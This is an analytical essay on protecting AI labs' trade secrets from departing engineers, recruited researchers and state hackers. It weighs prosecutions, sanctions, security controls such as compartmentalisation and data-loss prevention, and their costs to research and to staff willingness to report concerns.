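It is still plausible that prosecutions discourage people from reporting foreign contacts. An engineer who tells the security team about a lunch with someone from a Chinese talent programme creates a record of contact with a foreign state. If the engineer has read about Hu and Chen, keeping quiet may seem safer. Supporters of strict enforcement can answer that prosecuting concealment gives everyone a reason to disclose. That works when people know what they have to disclose and trust investigators to treat an honest report as innocent. Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen, which suggested that even they were unsure what the rules required.

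A lab can promise not to punish staff for honest reports, but it cannot promise that the FBI will take no interest in them.

### Offenders in and out of reach

Whether US courts can punish a thief depends heavily on where the thief is and wants to live. Ahmad Abouammo, who stayed in the United States, received 42 months for his part in the Saudi spying at Twitter, while Ali Alzabarah flew home and avoided a trial. A self-motivated insider who hopes to join another American lab has the most to fear from prosecution or an injunction. One who plans to start again abroad will probably be safe after boarding a flight, as Ding might have been if he had had one more day.

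A foreign intelligence officer is usually safe from arrest unless he travels abroad. Xu Yanjun, the MSS officer who pursued GE Aviation, faced an American court only because he travelled to Belgium in April 2018. A federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022. According to press reports, he went home two years later, having served about a third of his term, in an exchange that freed three Americans held in China. The same reports listed Ji Chaoqun, an insider Xu had helped to direct, among the prisoners the United States released.

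The exchange made prosecution less of a deterrent to other officers, who can now hope their government will trade for them. Some deterrent remains, since Xu spent more than six and a half years in custody and can hardly work under cover again. Prosecuting him also gave the US government someone to trade for its own citizens.

Hackers who stay in their own country have even less to fear. In 2014 the Department of Justice indicted five Chinese army officers for breaking into American companies, and none of them has stood trial. In January 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker it linked to the MSS and to a breach of the Treasury Department's network, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*. The State Department was also offering up to $10 million for information on state-directed hackers who attack critical infrastructure. Prosecutors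 announced charges against Yin that March but did not have him in custody. Indicted hackers can, however, be arrested when they travel abroad, as another Chinese suspect, Xu Zewei, was in Milan that July, when Italian police detained him at America's request.

Pressure on the state may be a stronger deterrent than charges against individuals. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply since mid-2014. That period included the indictment of the five officers, a threat of sanctions, and a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. But the fall may also have happened because China was reorganising its armed forces, or because some hackers had become harder to detect. By 2018 American officials were again accusing China of widespread commercial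 hacking, so any restraint was short-lived.

Prosecutors had no more success against a state-owned company. In 2012 they charged Pangang, a Chinese industrial group, and three subsidiaries with obtaining DuPont's secrets through Liew. The group had allegedly contracted to pay Liew about $28 million. Pangang was the first company owned by China's government to face charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

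The group spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons, then claimed the immunity of a foreign state. According to Sidley, the dispute over delivery helped prompt a change in federal court rules in 2016, and an appeals court rejected the immunity claims in 2021 and 2025. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the government dropped the case permanently without giving a reason. Future prosecutors can use the new rule and the immunity rulings, but foreign companies can see that this one resisted prosecution for 14 years and escaped punishment.

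Sanctions are much quicker than prosecution because they do not require a trial. On 19 October 2026 the State Department used a 2023 law against trade secret theft to sanction Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three linked firms. Two months earlier, Chhabria had found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the State Department did not have to prove that intent. The sanctions may include freezing assets in the United States and restricting access to banks, according to The Straits Times.

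Ding's lawyers had described Zhisuan as defunct, so the penalty probably did the company little harm. It matters more to MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising start-ups and denies that it invested in Zhisuan. Other Chinese investors with assets or business in America now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But an intelligence service that wants a model for its own use doesn't need these investors.

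## Three theft attempts against the same controls

The law does little to protect a lab from an intelligence service that wants a model for its own use, so the lab has to rely mainly on its own controls. It can compare these controls by imagining how the same set would perform against different thieves.

A hypothetical lab has 2,000 employees and eight security controls, all working as intended. It keeps the weights of an unreleased model, a one-terabyte file, on separate servers whose outgoing link carries one megabit a second. It is also developing six unpublished training methods, and about 30 people know each one in full. In one year, an engineer, a researcher and a foreign intelligence service each try to steal from the lab.

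### An engineer with a rival offer

The engineer accepts a job at a competitor and plans to resign three weeks later. He wants the design documents for the software that trains the lab's models. He wrote some of them and, like many of the thieves in the CERT cases, feels they are partly his.

He can open everything on his current project, but the lab has withdrawn his access to two projects he left last year. He tries to upload 200 files to a personal cloud account, but the lab bans such transfers, so its DLP software blocks the upload. He settles for about 15 pages that he can take out another way.

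UEBA flagged his unusual week of reading, but the alert was one of dozens and nobody had looked at it. When he resigns, the departure review of his past 90 days turns up both the alert and the blocked upload, and an investigator asks him to explain them. The lab has a good chance of recovering the 15 pages by asking for them or getting a court order, but it can't recover what he remembers.

Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over a similar dispute, involving claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

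### A researcher recruited in her third year

The researcher joined the lab honestly and passed its checks. In her third year she is in debt, and a man she meets at a conference offers to pay her for advice about the AI industry. He works for an intelligence service. At first he asks only about published work. Later he asks which training ideas her lab has tried and abandoned, and she tells him over dinner.

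Vetting could not have found a motive she did not yet have. Ekonomim's *Yapay zeka şirketleri sırlarını korumak için casuslarla kedi fare mücadelesi veriyor*, a Turkish account of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes AI companies' worry that checks at hiring may not be enough, because the risk can arise after someone has joined.

She copies nothing, opens only the files her job requires and does not resign, so most of the lab's software has nothing to detect. Compartmentalisation limits the loss to one of six methods, the only one she knows. But if that method turned up at a foreign company, the lab would still have about 30 suspects.

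The lab's best chance comes before she reveals anything, if a briefing has taught her to recognise and report such an offer. The briefing would also have to explain what is secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may not know which technical details to protect and which they could publish, and that people are less careful at dinners and receptions. A friendly stranger might get the same ideas from her without paying or recruiting her.

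### An update from a trusted supplier

The service also breaks into a company that makes server-management software and hides a back door in the software's next update. The lab waits 30 days before installing updates, but nobody discovers the back door in that time. The company has signed the update as genuine, so the lab installs it.

The intruders can now read much of the office network. The weights are on separate servers, and opening them requires an approved session and a second employee's consent. The intruders spend weeks looking for a way around these controls, using stolen accounts in ways their owners never did, which may produce UEBA alerts. If they reach the weights, copying all of them will take about three months, so the lab has time to notice the traffic and cut it off.

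The 200 files that the engineer wanted are on the office network, so the intruders could take those in minutes.

### How the eight controls compare

In the table, "stops" means a control would probably defeat the attempt as described. "Slows" means it would delay the thief, reduce the loss or make discovery more likely. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Access limits determine which files a person can open and when. Compartmentalisation also keeps people from learning about other teams' work in meetings and conversations.

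| Control | Engineer leaving for a rival | Recruited researcher | Supplier's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Slows: he has lost access to his old projects | Slows: she can pass on only what she could read | Slows: opening the weights needs a second employee's consent |
| DLP | Stops: it blocks the bulk upload | Little effect: she sends no files | Little effect: it mainly checks how staff send files, and intruders can use other routes |
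| Egress limits | Little effect: documents are too small | Little effect: a conversation does not cross the network | Slows: the weights take three months to leave |
| Departure review | Slows: it finds recent copying while the lab can still demand the files back | Little effect: she stays | Little effect: nobody resigns |
| UEBA | Slows: the burst of reading gives investigators a lead | Little effect: her activity is normal | Slows: stolen accounts may behave unlike their owners |
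| Compartmentalisation | Slows: he never learned other teams' methods | Slows: she knows one method out of six | Slows: one breached system does not open the rest |
| Vetting with staff briefings | Little effect: his motive arose after hiring, and he already knows the rules | Slows: she may report the first offer | Little effect: the service deceives a supplier, not an employee |
| Supply-chain checks | Little effect: he uses the lab's own systems | Little effect: she needs no software | Slows: they delay the update and may expose the change, but a signed product can pass |

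DLP has the only "stops" rating, and only because the engineer chose a route that the lab had banned. But several controls that only slow a thief can achieve much more together. Five of them hinder the intruders, and if each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing the operation before it finished, the lab would have about a 67 per cent chance of catching it. Only three controls hinder the researcher, and two of those limit what she knows but would not expose her.

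Access limits and compartmentalisation work against all three attempts, because people cannot pass on material they cannot reach. UEBA helps against the engineer and the intruders. The other five controls each work against only one attempt.

These differences do not follow the usual division between insiders and states. The researcher is an insider working for a state, but the controls aimed at insiders (DLP and departure review) and those aimed at states (supply-chain checks and egress limits) do nothing against her. A lab that divided its budget between "insiders" and "states" and spent it on those four controls would have no protection against her.

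### One budget and three possible purchases

To decide which control to buy first, the lab has to estimate its expected loss to each kind of thief. Suppose it expects to lose $10 million a year to self-motivated insiders and $40 million to states, including anyone a state recruits. It can afford one of three equally expensive controls. All figures in this example are invented.

| Control | Cut in insider loss | Cut in state loss | Loss avoided if states threaten 40 | Loss avoided if states threaten 10 |
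|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure review | 40% | None | 4 | 4 |
| Supply-chain checks | None | 10% | 4 | 1 |
| Compartmentalisation | 20% | 10% | 6 | 3 |

Compartmentalisation avoids more total loss than departure review when the expected loss from states is 40, although departure review is twice as effective against insiders. In that case, compartmentalisation avoids a loss of 2 from insiders and 4 from states. If the expected loss from states is only 10, departure review avoids more total loss.

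The order changes when the state loss is 20, or twice the insider loss. A lab therefore needs to judge whether the state loss is above or below that threshold, but it does not need a precise estimate. If it thinks losses of 10 and 40 are equally likely, the average is 25, and compartmentalisation is slightly better, with 4.5 against 4.

Beliefs about how well the controls work matter just as much. If compartmentalisation cut the state loss of 40 by 5 per cent instead of 10, each of the three controls would avoid a loss of 4. If supply-chain checks cut the state loss by more than 15 per cent, they would rank first. There is little published evidence to settle such differences.

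The best second control to buy depends on the first. After compartmentalisation, a lab that started with losses of 10 and 40 has 8 and 36 left. If each remaining control still removed the same share of what was left, supply-chain checks would avoid another 3.6 and departure review 3.2. That difference is far too small to trust, so the lab might sensibly pick whichever it can put in place sooner.

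The order also depends on whose losses count. If a company values the loss from state theft at 10 and a government values it at 40, the company will buy departure review when the government would have preferred compartmentalisation. Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

The least realistic assumption is that all the controls cost the same. A departure review takes up a few investigators' time, whereas compartmentalisation affects every researcher every day. If compartmentalisation cost one and a half times as much as the other controls, counting researchers' lost time, it would avoid only 4 for each unit of cost and lose its lead.

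### The dispute over cost and productivity

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed most about costs of this kind. Their first dispute was over advanced physical security, such as soundproofed rooms and buildings shielded to keep radio signals from leaking out. Some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, but most from the intelligence community considered them essential against a state.

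Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew best. Soundproofing and shielding would not have helped against any of the three attempts above, but the 2004 bugging of East Timor's cabinet room shows that intelligence services do eavesdrop on meetings. Soundproofing would not have prevented that either, since the microphones were inside the room. A lab worried about a device like the one found at OpenAI would do better to search its rooms and control which electronics people bring in.

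Some physical weaknesses are also cheap to fix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and nearly half took less than 15 minutes. The sponsor, 3M, sells privacy screens and so had an interest in an alarming result. But clear desks and screen filters cost so little that even a much lower success rate would justify them.

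The other dispute was over security measures that slow research or damage a lab's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security had these drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether protecting a particular lab's secrets was worth the disruption.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate that disruption, but a lab could. If each of 500 researchers needs one answer a week from another team, and the compartment rules add two hours of work to each request, the lab loses 1,000 hours a week, equal to 25 full-time researchers or 5 per cent of the team. If each researcher needs five answers a week, it loses 25 per cent. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether the compartments match the way people already work. Matching them is especially hard at RAND's level 5, where staff may not work across the top compartments, because AI researchers often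 have to combine ideas from several areas.

Competition makes even the smaller loss hard to accept. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", The Indian Express reported. This is one former employee's opinion, but it fits the complaints other staff had made to OpenAI's management.

### What secrecy costs research and recruitment

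No published study seems to have measured how much compartmentalisation slows an AI lab. The available evidence comes from other settings or from people with a stake in the answer.

Publication helped the field in the past. Semafor noted in 2024 that the wide circulation of Google's transformer paper had sped up the development of language models, including OpenAI's. Google has since shared little about how its Gemini models work. A security team could cite the same history to argue for secrecy, since Google's openness helped its competitors.

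*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, measures the effect of US government orders that kept more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War. Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view but reduced later invention that built on it. However, his study concerns what outsiders lost, and a company may want to stop outsiders from building on its work.

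Secrecy can also deprive a company of outside help. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told The Logic that some of its breakthroughs could not have happened without open collaboration, though she had an interest in promoting her own project. Cohere still held back some training data and performance improvements, which suggests that a lab can share some research while protecting the parts that matter most commercially.

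A lab may want competitors to use its safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, argues that when labs keep this work internal, teams probably repeat one another's experiments, and competitors may build more capable models without the safety techniques. The post gives reasons for this but doesn't count duplicated projects. Still, a lab should have a reason for classifying its safety methods at the same level as its training recipes.

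Secrecy may also help research. *Secret Innovation* presents a mathematical model of government research teams in which managers in open institutions refuse to approve risky early projects because they fear the political consequences. A team that can work in secret can gather evidence that its idea works before it asks for approval. This is a good argument for giving small teams some privacy from their managers, but it offers little support for compartments that managers run, because researchers there would need more approvals.

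Restrictions on publishing may also make hiring harder. techxpgaming's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research to give Google an edge* (2025), a blog's copy of a press report, cites seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists who said tougher vetting had made it harder to publish. Their complaints show frustration but don't establish how many people left or turned down jobs.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received and found that jobs which let them publish paid roughly a quarter less. An employer that forbids publishing may therefore have to pay more for the same person. Leading AI labs can afford to, and some researchers may care more about access to the largest models than about publishing. But a lab that offers only money will find it harder to keep people when a competitor offers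 more.

### Controls that work against each other

A lab can also weaken one control by strengthening another. The most serious conflict is between watching staff closely and needing them to report security concerns. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest combining records of building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of employees' communications to find people who may be a risk. At level 2, they want staff to be able to report security concerns without fear of reprisal. A lab can adopt both policies, but employees who feel watched may not believe that they can report concerns safely.

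A recent case at OpenAI could have this effect. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. A week before the dismissals, security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with that person.

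OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, because model designs are among the secrets a lab most needs to protect. But a colleague who receives a suspicious consulting offer might now worry that reporting it would lead to a search of their own phone. Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's staff report fewer approaches as a result.

Even a modest fall in reporting could matter. Suppose an intelligence service approaches 20 employees to recruit one, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The lab then has about an 88 per cent chance of hearing about at least one approach, which would let it warn everyone else. If surveillance makes people so wary that each person's chance of reporting falls to 2 per cent, the lab's chance falls to about 33 per cent. To make up the difference, the surveillance would need about an 82 per cent chance of exposing the operation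 on its own, which is very unlikely against someone who only talks over dinner.

If the chance per person fell only to 8 per cent, the surveillance would need to expose about 36 per cent of such operations. Supporters can add that surveillance also discourages theft and may catch people who would never report anything. The lab could limit the damage by having separate teams receive reports and investigate employees, and by publishing rules on when it will ask to see a personal phone.

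Monitoring software can also make a supply-chain attack easier. DLP and UEBA programs run on many machines and need wide permissions, so an intruder who compromises their supplier may gain the same access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list security tools with access to a lab's code among the suppliers that could expose its secrets, and SolarWinds' Orion was itself a monitoring product. Each tool a lab buys to catch engineers like the one above gives the intelligence service another supplier to attack, so the lab should put these tools through the same supply-chain checks as any other software.

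Job rotation, another level 4 measure, can expose misconduct but also spreads secrets. If a compartment has ten members and a new person takes over one post every six months, 14 people will know its secrets after two years. The lab can avoid most of this spread by rotating people within a compartment, or by rotating administrators who manage the systems without reading the research.

False documents planted as canary traps can mislead honest staff as well as thieves. A researcher who unknowingly tests an altered training setting could waste days of computing, so someone on each team has to know which version is real.

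The lab may also collect personal information that an intelligence service could use, such as the relationships that employees disclose at level 4. Randy Watt, the security consultant quoted by Mint, warned that spies may look for personal secrets to use for blackmail. A service that obtained those disclosures would know whom to approach and what to threaten them with, so the lab would have to protect the disclosures as carefully as it protects its training methods.
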